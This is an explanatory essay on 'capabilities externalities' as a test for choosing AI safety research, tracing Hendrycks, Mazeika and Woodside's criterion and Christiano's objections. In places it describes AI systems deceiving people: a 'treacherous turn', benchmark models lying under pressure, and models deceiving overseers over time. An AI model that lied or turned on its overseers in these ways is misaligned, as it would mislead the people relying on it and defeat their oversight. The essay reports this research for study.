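# Capabilities externalities as a criterion for choosing AI safety research

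## What the criterion asks and where it came from

Some research that aims to make artificial intelligence safer also makes it more capable. Suppose a research group working on truthfulness trains a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, and the model then gives a smaller share of false answers. The model may have become more honest, in that it stopped producing statements that conflict with information it already contained. Or it may simply contain more and better information than before, which would make it more useful for nearly everything, including uses that the group would deplore.

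When Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test for safety research in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), they used truthfulness as an example and divided it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model attaches the right confidence to its answers, so when it gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains seven times in ten. An honest model asserts only what it believes to be true. Greater accuracy makes a model better at most tasks, so they advised researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty instead.

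Another of their examples is training on user preferences. Developers collect people's choices between competing summaries, answers or pieces of code, and train a language model to produce the kind of output people chose. Because users prefer smarter models, this training can amount to making the model smarter, though developers often describe it as teaching the model human values.

### The test

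In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that an activity brings to people who had no part in deciding on it, such as factory smoke drifting over a town. A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research.

General capabilities are abilities useful across most tasks, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency. Skill in one application, such as climate modelling, does not count. Hendrycks and Mazeika tied the term to accuracy on typical tasks, sequences of decisions in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. They specified "typical" because, according to the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on average over every mathematically possible task, so no capability can be general across all of them. The term therefore concerns the much smaller set of tasks that occur in the world.

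Hendrycks and Mazeika's test starts from a comparison of three models. A researcher has model A, which does poorly on some measure of safety. She could produce model B, which scores higher on that measure but is otherwise no more capable than A, or model C, which scores higher and also has greater general capabilities. A paper that reported only the safety measure could make B and C look equally good. But C's extra capability makes its effect on overall safety unclear, because a more intelligent system can more easily avoid mistakes and can also more easily do deliberate damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not claim that the extra capability is bad in itself.

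The criterion has a weaker and a stricter form. In the weaker form, research should improve the safety-capabilities balance, meaning it should do more for safety relative to what it does for general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika also spoke of a ratio, but they rightly qualified the word with "so to speak", since safety and capability scores have no common unit and so can't be divided by each other. In the stricter form, which they suggested as the more precautionary course, research should avoid adding to general capabilities at all. Much of the later argument depends on which form a person has in mind, because a project with a large safety gain and a modest capabilities externality can meet the weaker form but not the stricter one.

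Both forms use the same baseline, which is the safety improvement that more capable models would bring anyway. Models often become safer on some measure merely because they have become better in general. Only improvement beyond this baseline, called differential safety progress, counts in a project's favour.

To test whether a method improves safety without substantially advancing general capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended measuring its effect on both the safety goal and something that correlates with general capabilities, such as scores in Atari video games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their example was anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those a model has processed before. Image classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better, so a method that improves detection only by raising accuracy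 makes the classifier no safer than it would have become by default. Some methods improve detection without substantially raising accuracy, and these meet the criterion.

The test applies to people who do research in the name of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected other researchers to keep improving general capabilities and did not ask them to stop. They hoped the two groups would work together much as security engineers work with other software engineers.

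### Existential risk and the order of inventions

Capability gains count against safety research under this criterion because of existential risk, though in most branches of engineering nobody would hold a more capable product against its designer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its early definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal) and reserved the name for those that are both global and terminal. The bad outcome of such a risk would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Genocide is terminal for the people it destroys but local in scope. A world war with conventional weapons would be global, but humanity could eventually recover from it. Extinction is the clearest existential catastrophe, but a permanent collapse that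 left survivors would also be one.

Bostrom concluded from this definition that people cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, as they have with fires, epidemics and road accidents, because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened. His list of possible causes already included a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, whose makers mistakenly give it the wrong goals. Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika used nearly the same definition, describing an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They noted that many people think the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is low, and that some estimates for the next century are in single-digit percentages, but argued that a risk of this size still deserves preparation.

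The criterion draws on what Bostrom called differential technological development, an idea also found in the 2002 paper. He argued that bans are unreliable. If a technology promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big, visible plants, some country or company will probably develop it despite a ban, and for certain technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people have some influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order, so Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he feared tiny machines that copy themselves and consume the living world, so he wanted defences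 in place before many powers had the means of attack. An advance that helps attack and defence equally is, with some exceptions, neutral for security.

Hendrycks and Mazeika cited Bostrom's paper when they wrote that safety researchers can "differentially" improve safety, and model C looks much like his neutral advance. But the criterion does not fit his proposal exactly. A vaccine and a biological weapon are different products, and a government can fund one laboratory and close the other. In AI, safety and capability are often properties of the same model, and one training method can raise both. The criterion also keeps only half of Bostrom's proposal, since it guides the work of safety researchers but does not address how fast everyone else works.

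A person can accept differential technological development and still welcome faster progress in AI. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help against other threats, for instance by shortening the period in which dangerous nanotechnology exists without adequate defences. Objecting to a capabilities externality therefore requires a further premise, that time before the arrival of very powerful AI is valuable, most obviously because people can use it to make such AI safe.

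### ML safety

The criterion is for choosing among research problems, and Hendrycks had helped to list such problems the year before. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave machine learning researchers a list of safety problems they could start on at once. (Machine learning, or ML, is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.) Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI posted the paper on 28 September 2021 and last revised it on 16 June 2022.

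They defined ML safety as machine learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. They focused on cases where greater capabilities can be expected to reduce safety, or where the problem would otherwise become harder within the decade. This focus points towards the criterion, because general progress will not solve a problem that worsens as models improve.

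The paper covers four areas of research. Robustness research tries to build models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and extreme events unlike any seen before ("Black Swans"). Monitoring research helps human operators detect malicious use, judge when to trust a model's predictions and find unexpected functions in the model. Alignment research tries to build models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely. Systemic safety research applies machine learning to the wider setting in which people run these systems, for example to defend against cyberattacks or help institutions make better-informed decisions.

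Hendrycks and Mazeika later connected the four areas to a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A driver can reduce the risk of a crash by going more slowly (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (less vulnerability). Similarly, robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, alignment lowers the hazard inherent in the model, and systemic safety can act on all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika then divided the product by the ability to cope with an accident after it happens. If people lost control of a strong AI system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would have no upper limit. The formula thus includes existential risk alongside terms already familiar to safety engineers.

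Researchers don't need to believe in existential risk to work on these problems. A maker of driverless cars wants its vehicles to recognise a tilted or half-hidden stop sign, and a bank wants to catch intruders. Hendrycks explained how each problem relates to existential risk in *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, whose readers already followed the alignment debate. Honest models, for example, would help to prevent a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Robustness to adversaries matters because a powerful system that pursues an imperfect, learned measure of human wishes would tend to find and exploit the errors in that measure. Hendrycks wrote that he and his coauthors had kept existential risk implicit in the paper so as not to lose academic readers.

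### The texts of 2022

Two texts made capabilities externalities an explicit concern. The first was *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of five forum posts by Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside. The first two posts are dated 9 May 2022 on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the discussion forum LessWrong. The series' three principles are that safety researchers should follow the working habits that have served machine learning well, keep capabilities externalities to a minimum, and attend to organisations, incentives and safety culture as well as algorithms. The second principle reflected a concern that a large research community could do considerable harm if it raised capabilities in the name of safety. The fifth post, *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), followed on 10 June and examined individual research problems, including how progress on each might affect general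 capabilities.

The second text, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, is a guide for researchers that Hendrycks published in the same month with Mazeika, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Its main part covers the methods of safety engineering, then how present work can influence AI systems far in the future, and then the balance between safety and capabilities. An appendix introduces the x-risk sheet, a 15-item form on which authors state how their paper bears on existential risk and general capabilities.

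The criterion and the sheet are separate, and a paper can satisfy either one without the other. People use the criterion to choose which research to do or fund, by judging whether a project would improve safety without a matching gain in general capabilities, using measurements where possible. The sheet is a written analysis that authors attach to a particular paper. A team could develop a better anomaly detector for factory cameras that leaves general capabilities unchanged, and never mention existential risk. Another team could fill in the sheet carefully and report that its method makes models more capable.

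The devices address a common question in ML safety, whether researchers can use a technical vocabulary and still keep existential risk in view. The vocabulary is attractive because it lets people with very different views about the future work on the same problem. But it also lets a doctoral student spend years on distorted photographs without learning why Hendrycks put robustness on the list. An x-risk sheet would require the student to write down a reason of that kind. The criterion addresses another danger of the vocabulary, that researchers can describe work that mainly raises general capabilities in the same terms as work that makes models safer.

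## The case for safety research that adds no general capabilities

Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika began their argument with the premise that intelligence can help or harm safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika supported the premise with the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, citing Aristotle and Hume. A person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind, and they thought the same could be true of an artificial agent. If an agent can be intelligent without behaving well, even if this is uncommon, a researcher who makes a model more intelligent can't assume that she has made it safer.

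Their second premise is that techniques that improve capabilities often improve safety scores too. In self-supervised learning, a model learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting a hidden part of a picture from the rest. This makes image classifiers more accurate and improves their scores on several tests of robustness and monitoring. Pretraining, in which developers train a model on a large, general dataset before training it for a particular task, has similar effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika helped show both results in 2019 papers. An agent that plans further ahead can pursue harder goals, and it may also take more care to avoid irreversible steps.

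Developers want these techniques because they improve capabilities, and will adopt them whether or not anyone is working on safety. A safety group that adopts one can therefore report a real improvement that would have happened without the group. Work intended to improve safety can also improve general capabilities. For example, researchers might teach AI systems to cooperate to try to prevent destructive conflicts between them. If they do this by making the systems better at games in which everyone can gain, the systems may also get better at planning in general.

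The two premises imply that a higher safety score is weak evidence of a safety contribution. A paper has to show that its model scores higher than an equally capable model would without the paper's method.

### The diagram of models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted their three models on a chart of a safety metric against general capabilities. Model B improves on model A only on the safety axis, and they called this improvement "orthogonal" to general capabilities, meaning at right angles. Model C differs from A on both axes, and they judged that it does not improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

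This judgement makes sense if one imagines a line across the chart that marks the usual safety score at each level of capability. C scores higher than A on safety, but if C lies on this line, its gain is only what its extra capability normally brings. A model above the line would have improved the balance between safety and capabilities, although it would still carry a capabilities externality. A model that became more capable but ended below the line would be less safe than expected for its capabilities, even though its makers could truthfully report that their safety metric had gone up.

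### ImageNet accuracy and anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika had data for such a line. They plotted image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet against their performance at detecting anomalies, measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, and its operator sets a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. A low threshold catches most anomalies at the price of many false alarms, and a high one does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic curve shows this trade-off. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of anomalies that the detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs that set off a false alarm. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input:

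AUROC = P(score of anomaly > score of ordinary input)

A detector's AUROC is the share of pairs of an anomaly and an ordinary input in which the anomaly has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50 per cent, and one that ranks every anomaly above every ordinary input has 100 per cent. For example, if two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three ordinary photographs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

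In the plot, more accurate classifiers tend to have a higher AUROC. Hendrycks and Woodside extended the trendline to 100 per cent accuracy and got an AUROC of only about 88 per cent. At that AUROC, even a classifier that never mislabelled an ordinary photograph would give the ordinary photograph a higher anomaly score than an anomalous one in roughly one pair out of eight. They concluded that improving accuracy will not be enough, and that researchers have to raise the AUROC that classifiers achieve at a given accuracy.

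How far 88 per cent falls short depends on the purpose, and Hendrycks and Mazeika had a demanding one. They measured reliability in "nines". A process that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so that 90 per cent success is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. Each further nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. They argued that a system which could cause an existential catastrophe needs ever more nines, since even one failure is permanent. AUROC is not the success rate of a whole safety system, but if one puts 88 per cent into the formula anyway, the result is about 0.9, which is less than a single nine.

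Later measurements support this conclusion better than they support the straight line. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison, using "out-of-distribution detection" as the name for anomaly detection. Accuracy and AUROC have a nearly linear relationship among models of low or middling accuracy. From about 75 per cent accuracy upwards, AUROC varies much more between models on one test, whose anomalies come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of photographs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covers 56 models and finds that AUROC, averaged over a range of detection methods, first rises with accuracy and then falls slightly among the more accurate models. The rank correlation in that upper range is −0.082, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfectly reversed order, so the trend could about as well be called flat.

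The exact 88 per cent figure therefore deserves little weight, because it comes from extending a straight line into a region where the models do not seem to follow one. But if the curve flattens, there is even less reason to expect accuracy alone to solve anomaly detection.

The 2025 results also suggest a weakness in the method. Among the highly accurate models, the choice of pretraining data could raise AUROC sharply while barely changing ImageNet accuracy. A model that improved this way would lie well above the trendline and look like differential safety progress, even though its developers may only have trained it on more photographs.

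### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that the trendline for some family of classifiers is

AUROC = 38 + 0.5 × accuracy

with both quantities in per cent. The numbers are invented, apart from the choice of a line that reaches 88 at full accuracy. Three teams start from the same classifier. One builds a larger network, another leaves the network alone and finds a better way to compute anomaly scores from it, and the last devises a new training method.

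| Model (all numbers invented) | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC on the line at that accuracy | Gain beyond the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 70 | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Larger network | 80 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Better anomaly score | 70 | 78 | 73 | 5 |
| New training method | 76 | 82 | 76 | 6 |

The larger network and the better anomaly score both raise AUROC from 73 to 78, but only the better anomaly score makes differential safety progress, because it gains the five points without changing accuracy. The larger network moves along the line, since an AUROC of 78 would be expected of any classifier with 80 per cent accuracy. A paper that reported only AUROC would make the two look equally good.

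The new training method is harder to judge because it has the highest AUROC and the largest gain beyond the line, but it also makes the classifier six points more accurate.

### Improving the balance, or adding nothing

A researcher who only wants to improve the safety-capabilities balance can welcome the new training method, since it lies above the line. Hendrycks and Mazeika offered the stricter standard to researchers who want to be more cautious. Under that standard, a researcher should prefer the better anomaly score, whose effect on safety is smaller but less mixed. The stricter standard does not call for less capable models, and Hendrycks and Woodside advised against methods that reduce capabilities because developers would be less likely to use them.

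In a forum discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano after the release of ChatGPT, Hendrycks defended choosing a smaller safety gain over a larger one. Christiano had argued that avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in the adoption of AI. Hendrycks accepted that the underlying aim is a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but he denied that researchers should make decisions by estimating that ratio. He drew on moral philosophy's distinction between a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, the method people use to choose. Someone may believe that the right action is always the one with the best consequences and still follow a rule against lying, because she knows she would judge the consequences badly whenever a lie was convenient.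 Hendrycks treated the ratio as the criterion of rightness and "keep capabilities externalities to a minimum" as the better decision procedure.

He named uncertainty, motivated reasoning, competition and the large rewards for building superhuman models as reasons to distrust case-by-case estimates. All four could affect a team at an AI company that finds a way to make models both more useful and somewhat easier to control. To defend the project by its ratio, the team has to estimate how much the added control will matter in systems that do not exist yet, and nobody can check that estimate for years. Meanwhile, the added usefulness brings in customers at once, the company is trying to keep up with its rivals, and the people making the estimate want to do the work. Even if they are sincere, they could find that the ratio favours their projects nearly every time. A rule against adding general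 capabilities leaves less room for biased judgement, since an outsider can at least check whether the capability scores went up.

Hendrycks was also considering what would happen if thousands of people took up safety research. He wanted their stated goal to be to measurably avoid general capabilities externalities, rather than to pursue whichever capabilities each of them expected to reduce risk later. He thought that the distinction between safety and capabilities had already eroded in many places, and that some alignment teams were hastening powerful AI as a result. He allowed that he might be more averse to risk than other people.

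The risk of motivated reasoning is a good reason to have a rule, but it does not determine how strict the rule should be. A field could, for example, allow small externalities where independent reviewers find a large safety gain. Researchers who follow the stricter standard will sometimes turn down projects like the new training method in the table, and Hendrycks's argument does not remove that drawback.

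### Measuring a method

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended measuring a method's effect first on the safety metric and then on correlates of general capabilities. In the second step, the researcher should find out whether people can use the method to increase general capabilities. Taken literally, this applies to more than the model the researcher tested. If a team tries its method on a small classifier and accuracy stays the same, another team might still use the method to make a large one more accurate.

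Hendrycks and Woodside counted efficiency among the general capabilities, so a method that halved the cost of training without changing accuracy would have an externality that did not show up in an accuracy score. They also suggested looking at how much compute and data a method needs and how easy it is to use, but kept its effect on general capabilities as the main question. For vision, Hendrycks regarded ImageNet accuracy as the main measure because it correlates strongly with performance on other tasks. Language models have no single equivalent measure, and many of their safety scores rise and fall with general capability.

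Because this criterion relies on measurement, no field is safety research by nature. If work on adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, Hendrycks thought, capabilities researchers would pour into the field, and safety researchers should leave it for something else.

### How the test sorts research

Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Hendrycks and Woodside counted calibration and honesty as safety goals, but accuracy as a capability. They thought a model that sought truth as hard as it could would be a general research machine, and that people would probably use it for capabilities research.

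Calibration is the easier of these to isolate. Many calibration methods take a finished model and adjust only the confidence it reports, so its answers stay the same. But some metrics used to measure calibration also reward accuracy, and Woodside and Hendrycks warned against the Brier score for this reason. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability that a model gives to an outcome and o is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model scores better only because it is more accurate. Woodside and Hendrycks preferred measures such as expected calibration error, which compares stated confidence with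 the share of correct answers and would give both models a perfect score of zero.

Honesty is harder to measure, because a researcher has to know what a model believes before she can tell whether it is lying. In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks saw little evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable, and they suspected that dishonesty might work better for more capable models. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested the distinction between honesty and accuracy on a large scale in *The MASK Benchmark*. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the researchers, so the test was not independent.

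Ren and colleagues wrote about 1,500 examples, each built around a factual proposition such as the American poverty rate in 2020. They asked a model about the proposition several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also gave the model a prompt that pressured it to state something false, for instance in a press statement. If its statement under pressure contradicted its belief, they counted the statement as a lie. If the belief was false, they counted it as an inaccuracy. None of the 30 models they tested was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases.

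For 27 models, Ren and colleagues could also compare the results with the amount of computation used in training, which is a rough guide to general capability. Accuracy rose with computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), whereas honesty fell (−0.60). This is what one would expect from the decomposition, and it suggests that developers who want honest models can't simply wait for more capable ones. The size of the fall is less certain, because they did not count a lie when a model had no consistent belief. Larger models had consistent beliefs more often, so smaller models may have scored better on honesty partly because they had fewer chances to lie.

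Two simple methods made two small Llama 2 models more honest without any attempt to teach them new facts. Instructing the models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Training that pushed their internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. The models still lied in some cases.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction between dishonesty and incompetence, but cautions that honesty cannot be workably defined where researchers cannot tell what a model believes. Tools that reveal a model's beliefs can themselves have a capabilities externality. Woodside and Hendrycks noted that lie detection might uncover hidden knowledge in a model, which others could use to get more advanced behaviour from it. They suggested studying a model's general concept of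 truth instead of extracting specific knowledge.

Companies had long collected people's choices between search results, translations or advertisements to improve their products. Hendrycks and Woodside saw training language models on people's preferences as much the same practice. A person who picks the better of two summaries shows the developer what a good summary looks like, so a model trained on many such choices gets better at summarising. Hendrycks and Woodside also doubted that these preferences would be a good guide in unfamiliar circumstances, since people's choices are often inconsistent and depend on the situation.

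Woodside and Hendrycks recommended machine ethics instead, which is research on models that understand ethical considerations and act on them. Such a model might learn to recognise goods like friendship and knowledge, or the moral weight of a promise. They expected fewer capabilities externalities because ethical theories contain much less information about how to perform ordinary tasks. But they warned that a model judging actions by their consequences has to predict those consequences, so a researcher could easily start building better predictors in the name of ethics. They advised researchers to rely on the predictive ability of existing models.

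This part of the case rests on what the data contain, not on measured effects. It also requires someone to decide which ethical considerations a model should learn, and Woodside and Hendrycks listed the objection that ethics is too unsettled to hand to a machine.

An adversary can often make an image classifier commit an absurd mistake by changing the image slightly. General progress had done little to fix this by 2022. Woodside and Hendrycks reported that no model matched human robustness even on MNIST, a very simple collection of handwritten digits. Nearly all methods for making image classifiers more robust failed to improve their accuracy on unaltered images, and the standard method, training on images altered by an adversary, sharply reduced it. Research on adversarial robustness for images therefore easily passes the test of adding no general capabilities, but developers may refuse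 a defence that makes their product worse. Robustness research on text can fail the test, because adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve language models in general.

**Anomaly detection.** Most researchers in this area try to get better anomaly scores from a fixed model, like the second team in the invented example, so the model's other abilities don't change. Some common ways of raising a classifier's accuracy even make anomaly detection worse. Woodside and Hendrycks reported this effect for mixup, in which developers train a classifier on blends of two images. This is a further sign that general progress in image recognition doesn't reliably improve anomaly detection.

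They judged several other areas similarly. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret signal, deals with attacks and defences too specialised to make models better at anything else. Making an agent averse to gaining power would tend to limit its abilities. They also judged that attempts to understand how models work internally had not helped anyone build better ones, though this covered only the record up to 2022, and later research could overturn it.

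### Two objections and a concession

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that many important and neglected safety problems can be studied with existing models. Others think safety work needs more capable models, because certain dangers, such as a model that deceives its overseers over a long period, may appear only in systems that can reason and plan well. But many people already work on capabilities, so one more adds little. Safety researchers can let the rest of the field build more capable models and then use those models to study the problems that depend on them.

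Honesty research has roughly followed this pattern. In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks conceded that researchers were studying lies in contrived situations, often by goading models into lying. Three years later, Ren and colleagues could test a wide range of highly capable models that companies had built for their own reasons. The example is not conclusive, because some of these companies have defended building such models partly by arguing that safety research requires them. If every developer who cared about safety had held back, the models might have come later or from other developers.

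The other objection comes from laboratories that trust their own intentions. They argue that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, it should be a careful organisation, which must therefore advance capabilities as fast as it can to stay ahead. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it highly doubtful that any laboratory could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even a laboratory that could, they wrote, might reduce risk more by spending the same resources on safety research. Racing also adds to the competitive pressure on every laboratory, including the one that races, and in discussing accidents they listed such pressure among the things that lead organisations to cut corners and ignore warning signs.

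This answer is weaker than the one about studying future problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika showed that a lead would be hard to keep, but a laboratory might value even a short lead if it expected its rivals to be reckless. Whether it should race then depends on how much worse its rivals would behave and how much they would speed up in response, neither of which Hendrycks and Mazeika estimate.

Hendrycks and Woodside granted that safety research can contribute to faster AI, since companies are more willing to deploy systems that people regard as safe, but they considered this effect very small beside that of direct work on capabilities. They also granted that there would be more reason to accept capabilities externalities if safety researchers could one day make no progress without them. They thought this was not yet the case, because they could name more than a dozen lines of research in which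 people could still avoid such externalities. They rejected the plan of working on general capabilities for years in order to start on a safety problem afterwards. Their concession about externalities makes the rule against adding general capabilities depend on a judgement about how much useful safety research can still be done under it, and researchers who would like to build more capable models have an interest in judging that little can.

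## The case for weighing safety gains against acceleration

Paul Christiano opposed the rule against capabilities externalities while sharing many of Hendrycks's assumptions. Their exchange was in the LessWrong comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* (January 2023). In the interview, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told an audience member that people talk about capabilities and alignment as "orthogonal vectors" although the two are "almost the same thing".

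Christiano rejected the safety benefits of more capable AI as a reason for building it. More capable systems may understand better what people want and help keep other AI systems in check, but he thought the relevant question was how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability. If smart systems will understand that they shouldn't kill people, building them sooner makes nobody safer, because the less intelligent systems before them weren't going to kill anyone either. Hendrycks and Mazeika use much the same baseline when they discount safety gains that more capable models would bring anyway.

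Christiano and Hendrycks largely agreed on what counts as a gain in safety, but disagreed about what a researcher should do when such a gain comes with a capabilities externality.

### Ten units against one

Christiano compared research that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with research that produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities, where each unit takes a similar amount of labour to discover. He thought the second was better.

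Someone who chose by the ratio of safety to capabilities would have to disagree, since 10 divided by 1 is 10, while 1 divided by 0 is infinite or undefined. The ratio takes no account of size. A project that produced a hundredth of a unit of safety and no capabilities would also beat the ten-unit project. Hendrycks had accepted a better ratio as the underlying aim, though not as something for researchers to estimate case by case. Christiano disputed the aim as well, and proposed something closer to a difference:

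Net benefit = safety progress − X × timelines acceleration

Safety progress has to mean progress beyond what greater capability brings by itself, for the reason Christiano gave against Altman. Timelines acceleration is how much sooner very powerful AI arrives because of the work. If another group would have published the same method a month later, publishing it now can accelerate timelines by at most a month. X is the amount of safety progress that one unit of time is worth.

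If one unit of capabilities causes one unit of acceleration, the larger project is worth 10 − X and the smaller one is worth 1. They are equal when X is 9. Between 9 and 10 the larger project still does some good, but less than the smaller one, and above 10 it does net harm. For any two projects the verdict flips at

X = (difference in safety progress) ÷ (difference in acceleration)

Suppose safety progress is measured in weeks of the whole safety field's present output. A team can build a lie detector for language models, which is worth 2 weeks and accelerates nothing. Or it can develop a training method that makes models easier to control and also more useful, which is worth 20 weeks but brings very powerful AI forward by one week. If that week of acceleration does as much harm as losing X weeks of safety progress, the training method has a net value of 20 − X weeks, so it is the better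 choice only if X is less than 18.

| X (all numbers invented) | Lie detector | Training method | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19 | Training method |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | Training method |
| 18 | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 30 | 2 | −10 | Lie detector |

X would be 1 if a week were valuable only because it let the safety field keep working at its present pace. It would be about 10 if the lost week came from a later period when the field was ten times as productive, which is plausible if investment in safety grows as the danger gets closer. Other people also need time, for instance to draft laws, develop ways to verify how countries use their computing hardware, or campaign for a pause in AI development. Anyone who expects more from these efforts than from technical research will choose a high X and will probably also give a low estimate of the safety progress.

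Some people would choose a very low X. In the same interview, Altman said the safest world he could imagine was one with a short timeline and a slow takeoff, in which very powerful AI arrives soon but then improves gradually. On that view, acceleration might do no harm or even help. A milder reason for a low X is that progress can build up during a delay, then arrive faster and more abruptly when the delay ends.

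The formula therefore separates three things that people can disagree about, though it doesn't settle the dispute. It is also broader than Hendrycks and Mazeika's criterion, because its second term covers acceleration from any cause, whether or not capability scores go up. When two projects are expected to make equal safety progress, the formula favours the one that accelerates AI less, so Christiano's view also gives researchers a reason to care about externalities. He rejects only the idea that they should avoid externalities almost regardless of what they give up to do so.

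### A rule where an estimate is needed

Christiano thought the dispute should be quantitative, and complained that he had seen no reasonable rough calculations that supported so much emphasis on capabilities externalities. He compared the emphasis to deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even if they have better consequences. He said he didn't much believe that ends justify means, but thought most of the good arguments for deontology don't apply to capabilities externalities.

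He did not list those arguments, but the rule against lying shows what he could have meant. People defend it because a lie wrongs the person deceived, because others rely on the rule, and because liars easily persuade themselves that a particular lie is harmless. A researcher whose safety method makes a model slightly more capable has deceived nobody, and nobody has relied on a promise from her. But she too could easily persuade herself that a particular capability gain is harmless, and Hendrycks's defence of the rule as a decision procedure depends on that risk.

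Biased estimates can reverse the choice between projects. Suppose researchers overstate every safety gain by a factor of k and understate acceleration by the same factor. In the example above, the lie detector is then really worth 2/k and the training method 20/k − kX, so the lie detector becomes the better choice when X exceeds 18/k² rather than 18. This threshold is 4.5 when k = 2 and 2 when k = 3. A team that believed X was 10 would choose the training method by a comfortable margin on its own estimates, but with a twofold bias in both, the training method would actually do net harm.

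This supports Hendrycks more than Christiano acknowledged. A team can easily be wrong by a factor of two about quantities nobody has measured, especially if it has a product to sell. Christiano also has a stake in the dispute, because he did early work on training models from human feedback, one of the main cases at issue.

Yet a field could also address the bias by requiring a large margin, so that a project with a capabilities externality goes ahead only if it still looks good after halving the estimated safety gain and doubling the estimated acceleration. The errors may also not all run in one direction. Christiano thought that people in the safety community tend to overestimate the importance of their own research, which would make them overstate both the good it does and the acceleration it causes. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post critical of his position, quotes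 him as expecting incidental capabilities progress from safety research to be "a small part of total progress". If he is right, the acceleration term is very small for most safety projects, and even a large error in it changes few verdicts.

A rule also leads to errors, and they are harder to notice because nobody learns what a dropped project would have achieved. Following the rule still takes some estimating, since people have to judge what counts as a minimal externality. It is probably better to use estimates where the gap between projects is large and independent people can check it, and to keep something like Hendrycks's rule for close cases and for teams with money at stake.

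### Work that can wait

Christiano had more sympathy for a narrower restriction, on building larger models early to study their safety problems. He thought laboratories should do the research that works well at the current scale, design experiments that detect problems faster, and prepare to work on more capable models as they become available. He called the issue complicated and far from a "slam dunk", but said he was not persuaded by the arguments he had heard from OpenAI and Anthropic for building larger models early.

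Christiano gave two reasons for treating work that deliberately advances capabilities to enable safety research differently from safety work that advances them as a side effect. First, a group that sets out to improve capabilities will usually improve them more than a group that does so by accident. Second, the safety research can wait. If a model of a certain size will exist in two years anyway, a laboratory that builds it now can start the safety research two years earlier, but researchers could have made the same findings later. He accepted that earlier findings are worth something, but warned that researchers are systematically tempted to overvalue being the first to make an easy discovery.

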